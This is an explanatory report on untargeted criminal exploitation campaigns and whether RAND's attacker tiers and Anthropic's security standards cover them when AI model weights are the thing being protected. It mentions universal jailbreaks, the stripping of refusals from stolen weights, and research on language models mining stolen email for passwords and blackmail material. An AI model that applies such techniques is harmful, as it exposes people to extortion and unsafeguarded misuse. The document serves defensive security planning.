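# Criminal mass-exploitation campaigns and the attacker tiers AI developers prepare for

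## Mass exploitation and attacker tiers explained

A mass-exploitation campaign uses one software flaw to attack all or most of the organizations running the affected product. Security specialists call such an attack untargeted because the attackers do not pick their victims in advance. For example, a hospital and a bank that use the same file-transfer program can lose data on the same weekend.

Two campaigns made the pattern well known. Starting on 27 May 2023, the criminal group Cl0p used a previously unknown flaw in MOVEit Transfer, a file-exchange program, to steal data from its users' servers, according to CISA's *#StopRansomware* (2023), an advisory from the US cybersecurity agency and the FBI. By then the group made its money mostly by stealing files rather than encrypting them. The other campaign exploited ProxyLogon, a set of flaws in the Microsoft Exchange mail server that state-backed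 hackers were already using when Microsoft disclosed and patched them in March 2021. Criminals then broke into servers whose owners had not yet installed the patch.

Companies that build advanced AI models often define their security goals by the kind of attacker they expect to withstand, such as a criminal gang or a foreign intelligence service. Campaigns that don't target specific victims are hard to account for in such goals, and it is an open question whether they expose a developer regardless of which attacker it has prepared for.

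### One server, from flaw to patch

Suppose an insurance company runs a file server called ShareDock (an invented product). Customers upload claims documents through it, so it has to accept requests from anyone on the internet. That makes it internet-facing software, like a mail server or the gateway staff use to log in from home.

In January, a hacker studying a copy of ShareDock notices a flaw, or vulnerability: its login page mishandles one kind of input. The flaw does nothing on its own, so the hacker spends a few weeks writing an exploit, code that uses the flaw to make the server hand over files without a password. In February the hacker begins using the exploit, without the vendor's knowledge. The flaw is now a zero-day, meaning that attackers are using it before the vendor has a fix. The name refers to the number of days the vendor has had to deal with the problem, as the US research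 organization RAND explains in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024).

In March the vendor spots strange entries in a customer's logs, finds the flaw in ShareDock and publishes a warning together with a patch, a change to the installed software that corrects it. The danger to the insurer probably rises that day. Risk usually goes up once a flaw is public, because more attackers are likely to write exploits for it, according to Souppaya and Scarfone (2022) in *Guide to Enterprise Patch Management Planning*, published by NIST, the US standards institute. The situation is worse when a flaw becomes public before a patch is ready, sometimes by days, weeks or months.

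Meanwhile, the insurer has not yet installed the patch. Someone has to see the warning and work out which machines run ShareDock, and the claims department will not accept an outage before the weekend. The IT staff want to try the patch on a spare machine first, since a bad patch can break other things, but testing also gives attackers more time, a trade-off that Souppaya and Scarfone describe. On Saturday the staff check that the patch is genuine, install it, restart the server and confirm that the new version is running. The following Wednesday, a scan finds a second ShareDock server that a regional office set up years ago and nobody recorded. The insurer is not fully patched until the staff patch that server too.

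Even then, the patch fixes the flaw but doesn't remove anyone who used it to break in during February. And the insurer was quick compared with some organizations. RAND cites the SamSam ransomware, which hit systems between 2015 and 2018 through flaws identified in 2010 to 2012. It had reportedly earned its creators $5.9 million by 2018.

### How a mass campaign runs

A gang that wants to hit thousands of organizations needs a severe flaw in a widely used product. Sella Nevo, the lead author of RAND's report, explains in a podcast interview with Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*, that a flaw's severity depends on what it lets an attacker do and what the attacker must already have. The worst flaws let anyone on the internet run code on a machine without logging in, and a mass campaign needs something close to that. Such flaws are harder to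 find than flaws in niche software, and so more prized. A gang can search for one, buy one, or wait for a vendor to publish a patch and then attack customers who are slow to install it.

Next, the gang compiles a list of servers to attack. Internet-facing servers are designed to respond to requests from anyone, so an automated scan can find many of the machines that run a given product. The gang does not need to know who owns them. A script then tries the exploit on every address. Speed matters because the exploit becomes less useful once the vendor learns of the flaw and customers begin to patch. Wherever the exploit works, the script either copies files immediately or installs a web shell, a small program that lets the attackers return and run commands.

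Attackers make their money after the break-in. In early 2023, a few months before MOVEit, Cl0p ran a campaign against GoAnywhere, another file-transfer product, and claimed about 130 victims in ten days. According to CISA, over several weeks the group went through the stolen files and sent ransom notes to senior executives, whose names it had probably found in public sources. In the notes, it threatened to sell the data and to publish it on a blog that it claimed drew 30,000 to 50,000 visitors a day. This is data-theft extortion, which doesn't require disabling any computers. Other gangs encrypt their victims' systems, or sell the foothold, meaning the first system they control inside an organization, to somebody else. Cl0p's operators have also traded in such access.

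An operation against one chosen victim runs in the opposite order. The attackers start with the organization, find out which products it uses, and look for flaws in them, including obscure products that would be useless for a mass campaign. They might also bribe an employee or write an email that only one person would fall for. Little of this work can be reused against the next victim.

The basic difference is cost. Herley (2010), in *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, separates scalable attacks, whose cost hardly depends on the number of victims, from targeted ones, which take effort for each victim. In a simple model, if an exploit costs F to obtain and each further server costs c to attack, then attacking n victims costs F + nc, or F/n + c each. In a mass campaign, c is close to zero. RAND gives $500,000 as an example estimate for buying or developing a serious flaw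 in the Chrome browser; spread over 1,000 victims, that is $500 each. A targeted attacker can't spread costs this way, so Herley argues that they must pursue people worth more than the average, and need that value to be both visible and concentrated among a few people.

A company with a famous AI model is a fairly typical target for attackers who choose their victims, so it has good reason to plan against them. It also runs ordinary business software, which criminals running a mass campaign can exploit without knowing what company they are attacking.

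### Reach once attributed to states

A campaign's reach is the number and kind of organizations it breaks into. Very wide reach used to suggest that a government was responsible. In the interview with Rodriguez and Harris, Nevo gives the example of the SolarWinds operation, which began in 2019 and which investigators attribute to a group sponsored by Russia's foreign intelligence service. The attackers hid a backdoor, or secret way in, in updates to a widely used product, and 18,000 organizations installed it. They then chose more than 200 of these organizations for closer attention, including Microsoft and the US Treasury, and a human operator directed each intrusion.

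The SolarWinds attackers entered many organizations at once by corrupting a trusted update, then worked patiently inside selected networks. Criminals with "reach once attributed to states" can do something like the first step by exploiting a flaw that has no patch yet. Their wide reach does not mean they can do the second. In the GoAnywhere campaign, CISA reports no sign that the attackers moved from the file-transfer platform into the victims' wider networks.

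### What AI developers are guarding

An AI model like those behind chatbots is essentially a very large file of numbers, called model weights. Training adjusts the weights using enormous amounts of data until the model performs well. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model.

Model weights cost far more to produce than to use. RAND reports training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both models from 2023, while processing a thousand tokens, or about 750 words, costs less than half a cent. Someone who steals the weights avoids the training cost. Nevo worries most that the thief also escapes the developer's control. A company can watch how customers use its model and train it to refuse dangerous requests, but it can't see what someone does with a stolen copy on private machines, and that person can remove the refusals with a little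 further training.

The model's weights take up terabytes, so copying them out is easier to notice than copying a document. But customers expect to reach the model online at any hour, which limits how far a developer can isolate it. By mid-2024 two capable models had leaked, Meta's Llama and one from the French company Mistral. Nevo regards neither leak as much of a test of security, because both companies had been sharing the weights fairly freely.

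### RAND's five tiers of attacker

Any description of how secure a set of model weights is must specify the attacker. For this purpose, RAND defined five tiers of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, in consultation with security and AI experts. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026) reproduces the definitions and applies the same tiers to training techniques and design know-how, which are secrets scattered across code, documents and conversations. The figures in the table are upper limits, so a tier includes any operation roughly as capable as the team described, or less capable.

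| Tier | Team | Time and budget for the operation | What the attackers start with | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1, amateur attempts | One person with limited professional expertise | Several days, up to $1,000 | No infrastructure, no access to the organization | Many hobbyists; experienced hackers making completely untargeted attacks |
| OC2, professional opportunistic efforts | One broadly capable person | Several weeks, up to $10,000 | Personal attack infrastructure, no access | Many professional hackers; capable groups in untargeted or lower-priority attacks |
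| OC3, cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider | Several months, up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure but no access; insiders have less money and skill but significant access | World-renowned criminal groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
| OC4, standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people from several professions, including human intelligence | A year, up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state resources such as legal cover | Many leading state-sponsored groups and foreign intelligence agencies |
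| OC5, top-priority operations by the top such institutions | 1,000 people, with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years, up to $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built up over decades | The handful of operations that the most capable states prioritize most |

Each tier has a security level of the same number, SL1 to SL5. RAND says that SL1 and SL3 systems can likely thwart operations of the matching tier, OC1 and OC3, but that SL2 and SL4 systems can likely thwart only *most* operations of theirs. An SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most top-priority operations, and in 2024 RAND judged that nobody could yet build one. Each level includes the protections of the levels below it. From SL3 upward, RAND also includes independent security layers, which do not share a weakness, so if one breaks the others still hold. SL3 has two of these layers, SL4 has four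 and SL5 has eight.

Likewise, each tier by definition includes the capacities of all the lower ones, so a developer that can withstand OC3 should also be able to withstand OC1 and OC2. If a mass campaign ranks at or below the tier a developer has prepared for, the developer should, in theory, already be protected against it.

RAND acknowledges that a single scale is a simplification. Attackers differ in funding, expertise, staff, existing access and infrastructure, and the scale combines these into one number. OC3, for example, includes both a ten-person gang and a lone employee with a grudge and a valid password. RAND groups them because defending against either takes a comparable investment. The tiers also rank operations, so the same gang can mount an OC3 operation against one company and another that appears to cost much less per victim against thousands. RAND's descriptions of OC1 and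 OC2 both mention untargeted attacks, but it is far from obvious that a campaign like MOVEit belongs in either tier.

RAND also built the scale around the theft of weights. When its experts scored how feasible each method of attack was, they counted an attack as successful only if it brought the attacker closer to the weights. Running code on a random company device with no useful permissions did not count. A developer could therefore, in principle, protect its weights to the level it chose and still have its payroll files published on Cl0p's blog.

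## Two views: tiers fail against mass campaigns, or already cover them

If Cl0p published a developer's payroll files but the model weights stayed safe, one person might conclude that the developer's attacker tier had failed. Another might reply that the tier had worked, since the weights were safe, or that the developer must not have met its tier.

Neither view has an organized camp behind it, and most of the premises come from research on other questions. Herley's *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* tries to explain why so many careless internet users escape harm, and RAND's work is about protecting model weights from theft. Neither Herley nor RAND drew a conclusion about mass campaigns against AI developers, so the last step in both arguments is an inference from their work.

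### The argument that tiers fail

1. Finding a flaw and turning it into an exploit costs a lot once, and using the exploit on another victim costs very little. RAND says this of flaws in widely used software.
2. An attacker with such costs earns most by attacking every reachable user of the product. "You attack everyone as often as possible," Herley told the workshop where he presented his 2010 paper, according to Threatpost's *The Economics of Targeted Attacks*.
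3. A tier describes what a single operation can do. RAND defines its feasibility scores this way, and warns that many attempts are more likely to produce a success than one.
4. The tier a developer has chosen does not settle whether it runs the product. None of these authors states this premise, but the argument can't do without it.

It follows that a mass campaign can reach a developer whatever tier it has prepared for.

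These costs favour scalable attacks. *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* (Herley, 2016) calls an attack scalable only if attacking twice as many victims costs much less than twice as much, or C(2N) ≪ 2·C(N), where C(N) is the cost of attacking N victims.

A mass attacker also doesn't have to choose targets. Suppose that one target in 10,000 is worth attacking, and that a selective attacker needs one attack in 20 to pay off. Herley calculates that this attacker must find a visible trait 500 times as common among the worthwhile targets as among the rest (1/20 divided by 1/10,000). For comparison, by his figures a positive mammogram is only about 14.5 times as common among women with cancer as among women without it. Because a mass attacker attacks everyone, a developer gains little by looking unprofitable or keeping a low profile.

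RAND draws a related distinction between target-specific vulnerabilities, which an attacker looks for after choosing a victim, and ubiquitous ones, which are in software so common that almost any victim is likely to run it. For example, researchers reported 21 high-severity flaws over nine years in OpenSSL, a leading implementation of the encryption that protects web traffic.

However, RAND expects the buyers and finders of ubiquitous flaws to be "larger-capacity groups", such as states. Its two examples are WannaCry, which infected 200,000 computers in 150 countries, and NotPetya, which caused more than $10 billion in damage. The US government has attributed WannaCry to North Korea and NotPetya to Russia. So RAND supports the claim about costs, but its examples don't show that criminals can pay them.

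A developer might be right that it can stop nearly any single operation of a given tier and still be wrong to expect a decade without a breach. If each attempt had a 5% chance of success and the attempts were independent, the chance that at least one of 20 succeeded would be 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. This is a problem for tiers in general, but mass campaigns make it worse because the attacker doesn't need a reason to include any particular company.

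### What the work-averse attacker does

*The Work-Averse Cyberattacker Model* (Allodi, Massacci and Williams, 2021) uses the same costs to explain when attackers build new exploits. In the model, an attacker won't build a new exploit while an old one still brings in enough money.

In the model, a flaw affects a share θ of N machines. Owners patch at a rate λ, so Nθe^(−λt) machines remain vulnerable after time t. The model ignores the cost of keeping an exploit working because it is so small. The paper also cites evidence that owners can take more than six months to patch 90% of vulnerable systems. If it took exactly six months at a steady rate, half the vulnerable machines would still be unpatched after about eight weeks, which gives attackers ample time to use an exploit.

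The attacker puts off building a new exploit as long as

C / (rN) > [δ / (λ + δ)] × Δθ

Here C is the cost of the new exploit, r is the revenue from each machine, δ is the rate at which the attacker discounts future income, and Δθ is the extra share of machines that the new exploit would compromise. The left side is the cost of the exploit as a fraction of what the attacker would earn from all the machines combined.

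If the new flaw is in the same version of the same program as the old one, it opens no extra machines, so Δθ is zero and the attacker should never invest in exploiting it. If it is in a popular product that the attacker has no other way into, Δθ is large and the investment may be worthwhile. The argument against tiers relies on a similar premise, that the best candidate for a new exploit is a product that very many organizations run, whoever they are.

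The same model also predicts that mass attackers will be slow to exploit new flaws, which weakens that argument. Allodi and colleagues tested their predictions on attacks that the security firm Symantec recorded on more than a million machines. After a first attack, it took around 800 days before a machine was more likely to face an attack on a new flaw than a repeat of the old one. They say that mass attackers seldom develop their own exploits and mostly take them from a shared pool, while specialized groups use zero-days against a few valuable targets. If this pattern held everywhere, a developer that patched promptly would face much less risk from mass campaigns.

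The model may not hold for today's extortion gangs. The researchers extracted the data in July 2013, and Symantec could only record attacks that matched a known signature, so exploits nobody had noticed would tend to be missing. The results for server software were also mixed, and Cl0p did not wait for a shared pool of exploits when it attacked MOVEit. The model's account of attackers' costs seems more reliable than its account of who uses zero-days.

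### Does a tier decide what software a developer runs?

The weakest premise is that a developer's tier has no bearing on which products it exposes, though this premise has some support. Developers often attach security levels to models, whereas a mail server belongs to the whole company. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's framework that recommends level 2 for models that could help with certain weapons of mass destruction, because the "costs to innovation" of going higher are likely not warranted. It recommends level 4 for models that could automate machine-learning research. These decisions depend on what a thief could do with the model, so they don't obviously lead a developer to replace the file-transfer program that its legal department uses.

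But RAND includes the surrounding network in its security levels, and describes the main theme of SL3 as aggressively reducing the attack surface (everything an attacker could try to exploit). At SL5 it calls for software that the developer wrote itself or obtained from an extremely reliable source. A developer that followed this guidance would run fewer exposed products than its peers, so the premise is false as a strict claim. It is more defensible to say that preparing for a higher tier doesn't guarantee that a developer avoids the product that the next campaign exploits.

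An opponent of tiers can also cite RAND itself, which says that general security frameworks such as the NIST Cybersecurity Framework have "trended away from using predefined security levels" and now guide each organization to define its own requirements. RAND adds that a very prescriptive framework may distract an organization from its particular needs. This could happen to a company whose main exposure is one old file server.

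Still, RAND attributes the trend to a search for flexibility and doesn't cite mass campaigns as a factor. It keeps levels for AI developers because organizations left to themselves can reach "wildly different conceptions" of what good security requires. Those differences may be tolerable when a company risks only its own money, but RAND thinks they are less so when a theft could harm the public and when outsiders need to understand what a company has promised.

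### The argument that tiers already cover mass campaigns

1. Tiers rank operations rather than groups. RAND says that the title of each tier is only "an intuitive example" of who might belong there, and that the definition overrides it.
2. Untargeted attacks rank low. RAND mentions them in its two lowest tiers.
3. Since the tiers are cumulative, a developer that can withstand one can withstand those beneath it.
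4. From SL3 upward, defenders must assume that attackers have unexpected capabilities, and RAND names zero-days among them.

So a developer that has truly prepared for organized criminals has also prepared for a mass campaign, including one that uses a zero-day.

Under RAND's definitions, one gang can run operations of different tiers. So even if Cl0p is a world-renowned criminal group and such groups belong to OC3, its campaigns aren't necessarily all OC3 operations.

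Others describe the low end of the scale similarly. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, the security company whose chief executive co-wrote the RAND report, starts the tiers with "opportunistic, financially driven criminals". The developer Anthropic ordered attackers much as RAND did. The lower security standard in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* was meant to stop most opportunistic attackers. A May 2025 version said that the next standard covered even state-sponsored programs if they used "broad-based and non-targeted techniques". Anthropic comprehensively rewrote the policy in February 2026.

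In that 2025 wording, Anthropic explained "non-targeted" as meaning "not novel attack chains", and excluded about ten non-state groups able to build new exploit chains with zero-days. The argument could go wrong here, because a criminal campaign that uses a zero-day against every customer of a product is both untargeted and novel, which makes it hard to place if "untargeted" is taken to mean "unsophisticated".

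This argument depends more on the premise about zero-days. If a developer has designed its defences on the assumption that some of its software contains flaws it doesn't know about, an attack that uses one shouldn't be a disaster. RAND also distinguishes an attacker with two zero-days from one with 50. Monitoring and modest layered defences can stop the first, but the second may break through each defence in turn. A mass campaign normally relies on one exploit or a short chain, so it looks more like the easier case.

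All this applies only to developers that have reached the level in question. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), some developers commit to securing their weights against cybercrime syndicates and insiders, while others have made no public security commitments. A commitment alone doesn't stop attackers. Even if a developer meets its commitment, RAND's premises support a conclusion only about the weights, and don't show that criminals will fail to copy files from the first server they enter.

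### A narrower defence: only business data is exposed

A defender of tiers can accept that a mass campaign may reach a developer at any tier, and still argue that it reaches business data, such as payroll files. Losing that data would be serious, but the tiers were never meant to protect it. RAND built its scale around the theft of weights, and Anthropic likewise says that its security controls "aim to prevent the theft of model weights".

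The public record is at least consistent with this. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reports no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, although leading AI companies had suffered other breaches, including an infiltration of Microsoft's email systems. This is fairly weak evidence, since RAND warns that most state-grade intruders go undiscovered for years.

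A better reason to expect mass attackers to stop at business data is that going further takes effort for each victim. Herley stresses that turning access into money is usually the hard part. He notes that the "Nigerian prince" fraud starts as low-effort mass email and then becomes a slow manipulation of whoever replies. Extortion campaigns work similarly, with a script doing the break-ins and people then reading files and negotiating.

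The earlier cost formula, F + nc, omits this stage. If the attackers give m of their n victims individual attention, at a cost of e each, the total becomes F + nc + me. If e is $20,000, an invented figure, this attention would add $20 million for all 1,000 victims but only $100,000 for five. Attackers will therefore be selective, which benefits most victims, but a famous AI developer is an obvious candidate for individual attention.

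Giving each victim individual attention is also getting cheaper. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, observe that attackers have had to choose between attacking a few targets thoroughly and attacking many superficially, and argue that large language models will let them do both. They tested this on half a million emails from the collapsed energy company Enron. A conventional scanning tool found slightly more than 300 passwords, and just under 70% of its hits were correct. A language model found over 600, and more than 95% were correct. Processing the emails cost $1.50 with the conventional tool and roughly $60 to $100 with the cheapest suitable models. The model also found material for blackmail, such as an executive's affair, without human help.

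The experiment weakens the idea that a mass attacker will never learn which of its victims is special, and m can rise as e falls. It doesn't refute the narrower defence, because sorting email is very different from crossing a company's network to reach its weights.

The category of business data is also a problem, because RAND has since extended its tiers to training techniques and design know-how, some of which could easily be on a mail server or in a shared folder. If a developer wants to protect its methods as well as its weights, a campaign that reaches only ordinary office systems may already have taken something the tiers are supposed to cover.

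### Where the views part

The two arguments have much in common, including the premise that reusing an exploit takes few resources. They differ on four questions that evidence can help answer.

1. *How should a defender classify a mass campaign?* If the scale measures effort per victim, a campaign ranks low. If it measures the skill and money behind the exploit, the answer depends on the flaw. RAND reports prices for a single zero-day from $10,000 to $2.5 million, a range that starts at the whole budget of an OC2 operation and ends well above that of OC3.

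2. *Can criminals mount such a campaign unaided, and how often do they?* Allodi and colleagues would lead one to expect criminals who mostly reuse known flaws, as in the wave that followed ProxyLogon. MOVEit suggests that some find or buy their own. If those cases are rare, fast patching deals with most of the danger. If they are common, many victims will lose data before a patch exists.

3. *Does preparation change the chance that a campaign reaches a developer?* It probably won't change whether the campaign happens. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011), a Microsoft Research paper, argues that a mass attacker needs to profit on average across everyone's defences, and one careful company hardly moves that average. But the company may still keep itself off the list of victims. RAND asks for more frequent software updates as the levels rise from SL1 to SL3, which helps against known flaws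 and does nothing about a zero-day. Exposing fewer products would help against both.

4. *Does a foothold lead to the weights?* The narrower defence rests almost entirely on this. If attackers who enter through a file-transfer server can rarely get any further, a developer could be exposed to every mass campaign and still meet its tier. If they often can, then the choice of which victims to pursue lies with the criminals, and the developer's safety depends on what stands between that server and the weights.

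## Which attacker tier a mass campaign falls into

RAND advises readers to choose the tier that "best fits" the details of the specific operation, and to adapt their defences where the attack they expect differs from that tier's description. The tiers mark thresholds along a continuum, so some operations will inevitably fall near a border. A mass campaign that uses a zero-day is harder to place than these, because some of its details fit OC2 and others fit OC3.

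### Untargeted attacks in the security levels

RAND says that SL1 should stop hobbyists and "more experienced hackers who implement completely untargeted 'spray and pray' attacks". SL2 should stop many professionals who work alone, and "capable hacker groups when executing untargeted or lower-priority attacks". RAND lists world-renowned criminal groups at SL3 without specifying how they choose their victims.

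The word "when" in the SL2 description means that a group can belong at OC3 for its main work and at OC2 for its untargeted attacks. RAND doesn't explain why untargeted attacks rank lower, but the likely reason is that a group that attacks indiscriminately spends little time on any one victim. That would also explain why an experienced hacker drops to OC1 when sending the same attack to thousands of addresses.

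Effort per victim can't be the only factor, though, because RAND ranks a gang's untargeted attack above a lone hacker's. Skill evidently matters even in untargeted attacks, but how much is unclear. Neither description includes the kind of flaw that the attackers use.

Suppose a ransom gang finds a zero-day in ShareDock, the invented file server from earlier, and uses it on every ShareDock server it can find. This fits the definition of OC2, because a capable group is carrying out an untargeted attack. But it also fits the definition of OC3, because finding the flaw, writing a reliable exploit, scanning the internet and negotiating with hundreds of victims sounds like the work of ten experienced professionals over several months.

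### What counts as one operation

The disagreement is partly about what to count as an operation. Suppose the gang paid $500,000 for its exploit and its other costs are small. If the whole campaign is one operation, it exceeds OC2's $10,000 limit but fits within OC3's $1 million limit. If each victim counts as a separate operation, the cost per operation is $500,000 divided by the number of victims. With 40 victims that is $12,500, which is still in OC3's range. With 50 or more victims the cost fits within OC2's limit, and with 500 or more it fits within OC1's $1,000 limit.

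Counting by victim ranks a gang lower the more companies it hits. But each company faces the same exploit, so a developer is no safer when the gang also breaks into 499 others.

RAND makes a related point about states. Analysts often judge an attack's feasibility by its total cost, but a state that has already built its tools can launch another attack for much less. RAND says its own assessments may therefore understate the threat. By the same logic, a low cost per victim should make a mass campaign more worrying, so it would be strange to put the campaign in a lower tier because of it.

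The choice of tier matters most to a developer that has prepared for OC2 and no further. At SL2, RAND mainly asks for good basic practice applied everywhere. It doesn't tell defenders to assume that attackers may have zero-days until SL3. A developer that classes the ShareDock campaign as OC2 may therefore believe it is ready for an attack that its defences were not designed to stop. By definition, though, an SL2 system should thwart only *most* OC2 operations, so a zero-day campaign could be an exception and still count as OC2. The dispute makes little formal difference to a developer at SL3 or above, because it has prepared for both tiers.

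Ranking the break-in separately from what follows probably makes more sense. SL3 defenders should expect tools like a zero-day in a popular product, whether or not the gang chose its victims. Once the exploit works, copying whatever files are on the server takes no more than OC1 or OC2 skill. If the gang then notices that one victim builds famous AI models and assigns people to that victim, the gang has begun a targeted operation.

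That operation doesn't fit the scale neatly either. RAND defines the outside attackers in OC1 to OC3 as starting with no access to the organization, but this gang already has a foothold. It might also sell the foothold to a lone hacker, who could match OC2 in skill and budget but would start with access that OC2's definition rules out.

### How experts scored each method of attack

RAND also asked experts how feasible each method of attack is for each tier. It lists 38 methods, and four of them involve running code by exploiting software flaws:

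- flaws that have a patch
- flaws that someone has reported but the vendor has not fully patched
- individual zero-days
- "direct access to zero-days at scale"

The phrase "at scale" describes an attacker with a large stock of zero-days, so a gang that uses one zero-day against 1,000 companies still belongs in the individual zero-days tier.

Scores run from 1 (low feasibility) to 5 (high). Each is a rough estimate of the chance that a single operation from the given tier could carry out the attack on an average technology company with SL1 protections. RAND interviewed 32 people, including security staff at AI companies and government specialists. It collected estimates, showed the experts provisional scores, and held workshops where they could debate the scores. Most experts commented on fewer than half of the methods, and RAND describes the final scores as a "center of mass" of opinion,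 not a mathematical average.

The experts largely agreed about software flaws, except for zero-days at scale, on which their opinions differed widely. They also agreed more about OC1 to OC3 than about the two highest tiers. So their views on a criminal group with a single zero-day should be among the more settled parts of the exercise.

RAND used the scores to decide what each security level should include. If a method scored above 1 for a tier, the matching level needs some protection against it. Eight of the 38 methods scored 1 for every tier up to OC3 and higher for OC4 or OC5, so a developer concerned only with criminals can ignore those eight. RAND tells SL3 defenders to expect zero-days, so its experts presumably thought in 2024 that OC3 attackers could use them at least sometimes.

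A score combines three conditions: the target has the flaw, the attacker can exploit it, and the attacker is willing to do so if stealing the weights requires it. A mass attacker has already chosen one flaw, so the chance that a given company has it is roughly the share of companies that run the product. If that share is 2%, the exploit is unlikely to work against one particular company, but a gang that tried it on 50,000 companies would break into about 1,000.

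A score for a single operation reflects the 2%, but the gang's income depends on the 1,000. The developer's risk from this one campaign is still about 2%, and its total risk grows as other gangs attack other products.

The scores also count only steps towards the weights as successes. If the ShareDock gang copied personnel files from 1,000 companies, but none of the servers brought it closer to a model's weights, that would count as 1,000 failures. Criminals with zero-days could therefore score low and still be able to break into a developer's file server. Nor would a high score mean that a mass campaign is likely to reach the weights.

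The scores may also overstate what a typical criminal can do. Each OC3 score represents whichever attacker in that varied tier is best at the method in question. For zero-days, that is presumably a top criminal group. Any overstatement matters less for mass campaigns than for targeted attacks, because one top group is enough to hit everyone who runs a product.

### The scope of the ASL-3 Security Standard

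A developer can also name the attackers it has in mind, as Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) does for its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) Security Standard. The standard requires the company to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". It covers hacktivists, criminal hacker groups, organized cybercrime groups, terrorist organizations, corporate espionage teams, most of the company's employees, and state-sponsored programs that use broad, non-targeted techniques. It excludes state-sponsored programs that specifically target Anthropic, and about ten non-state actors.

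Read literally, the standard covers a criminal gang with its own zero-day as an organized cybercrime group, whether or not the gang chose its victims. The ten actors it excludes must have "state-level resourcing or backing" as well as the ability to develop "novel attack chains that utilize 0-day attacks". Finding or buying one zero-day doesn't give a gang the resources of a state. This reading is uncertain mainly because Anthropic didn't name the ten and may have been thinking of gangs known for their zero-days.

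State hackers who use a zero-day on everyone are harder to classify because they are on neither Anthropic's list of attackers in scope nor its list of exclusions. Anthropic equated "non-targeted" with "not novel attack chains", so a new exploit would seem to take these hackers out of scope. But the exclusion covers only state programs that "specifically target us", and these hackers do not target Anthropic specifically.

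The table shows how the two schemes treat five kinds of attack. The placements are interpretations of the wording, not rulings by either organization.

| Attack | RAND tier by effort per victim | RAND tier by the group's skill | Anthropic's 2025 standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal group uses a known flaw on everyone | OC2 | OC3 | In scope |
| Criminal group uses a zero-day on everyone | OC2 | OC3 | In scope, unless the group has state-level resources or backing |
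| State group uses a known flaw on everyone | OC2 | OC4 | In scope |
| State group uses a zero-day on everyone | OC2 | OC4 | On neither list |
| State group uses a zero-day on the developer alone | OC4 | OC4 | Out of scope |

A second document from the same month makes the scope less clear. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), which describes how the company put the standard into practice, includes "undifferentiated attacks from state-sponsored groups" in its summary of the scope but omits the remark about novel attack chains. Under that wording, a state campaign that used a zero-day indiscriminately would be in scope.

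However, the same summary excludes "advanced persistent threat (APT)-level actors", which is security specialists' term for skilled intruders who stay in a network for a long time, usually on behalf of a state. The summary omits the number ten and the condition about state-level resources, so a sufficiently skilled criminal gang might be out of scope. Anthropic quotes the full standard in an appendix, and that version should presumably prevail, but someone who read only the summary could place both kinds of zero-day campaign differently.

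The document also lists attacks on internet-facing servers as one of the ways into the company. So Anthropic had considered the route a mass campaign would take, even if it didn't discuss such campaigns by name.

### Why the exclusions may not suit extortion gangs

Anthropic's exclusions depend on what a thief would do with the weights, not simply on how hard the thief is to stop. Its stated reason for excluding attackers was that further testing should confirm that the model "would not meaningfully increase their ability to do harm". An intelligence agency with its own weapons scientists may learn little from a model that would help a novice.

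That reasoning works best for thieves who keep what they steal, but data-theft extortion gangs threaten to publish or sell it. If a gang published a set of model weights, its own ability to do harm would hardly matter, because anyone could download them, including the amateurs the standard was meant to keep out.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) records that in May 2025 the company narrowed the standard to exclude sophisticated insiders, meaning employees who have or can request access to the systems that handle weights. It explained that the weapons threat it was worried about involved large numbers of people using an unguarded model. It thought this was more likely to result from a universal jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that reliably gets past its safeguards, than from theft.

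Anthropic may have been right about which was more likely. But publishing stolen weights would also give large numbers of people a model without safeguards. By the company's own account of the danger, an extortion gang should be in scope regardless of its skill.

### The policy in force in late 2026

Anthropic's policy page, last updated on 2 December 2026, lists Version 3.4 as the latest, in force since July. This version no longer lists the attackers in scope. Anthropic says it found fixed lists of controls too rigid for future models and prefers to focus on the argument a developer should make about risk, including "what sorts of actors it should address".

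For models that could help people with basic technical training make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons, the company promises to "maintain or improve on" its ASL-3 protections. Only the 2025 documents specify which attackers those protections were designed for.

Anthropic partly answers this question in a February 2026 risk report, which says that most attackers would find it difficult to steal the weights of models under ASL-3 protections, except for sophisticated insiders and "attackers with nation-state backing". A criminal gang with its own zero-day is not part of that exception unless a state supports it. The exception does include state-backed hackers who only reuse a known flaw on everyone, an attack that the 2025 standard covered. The statement is therefore clearer than the 2025 standard about criminals but offers less assurance about states.

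The consequences of falling short have also changed. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the old policy committed Anthropic to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put the required protections in place in time. A dispute about which attackers were in scope could therefore, in principle, have led to one about whether to pause. The current policy separates Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the industry, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to following unilaterally.

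For the same class of weapons, Anthropic recommends "precautions against opportunistic theft of model weights", which comes close to describing a mass campaign. Its examples are central control of third-party applications and of software updates. Mass campaigns exploit third-party applications. "Opportunistic" describes how the thief comes across the weights, not how skilled the thief is, so it fits a gang that breaks in wherever it can and then discovers what it has. Of the two examples, only control over applications could also help against a zero-day.

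The recommendations become stricter as models become more capable. Anthropic suggests security roughly in line with RAND's SL4 for models that could help well-resourced teams develop new biological or chemical weapons, and for models that could automate or greatly speed up the work of top research teams. SL4 should cover both OC2 and OC3, so at that level it hardly matters which of the two a criminal zero-day campaign is.

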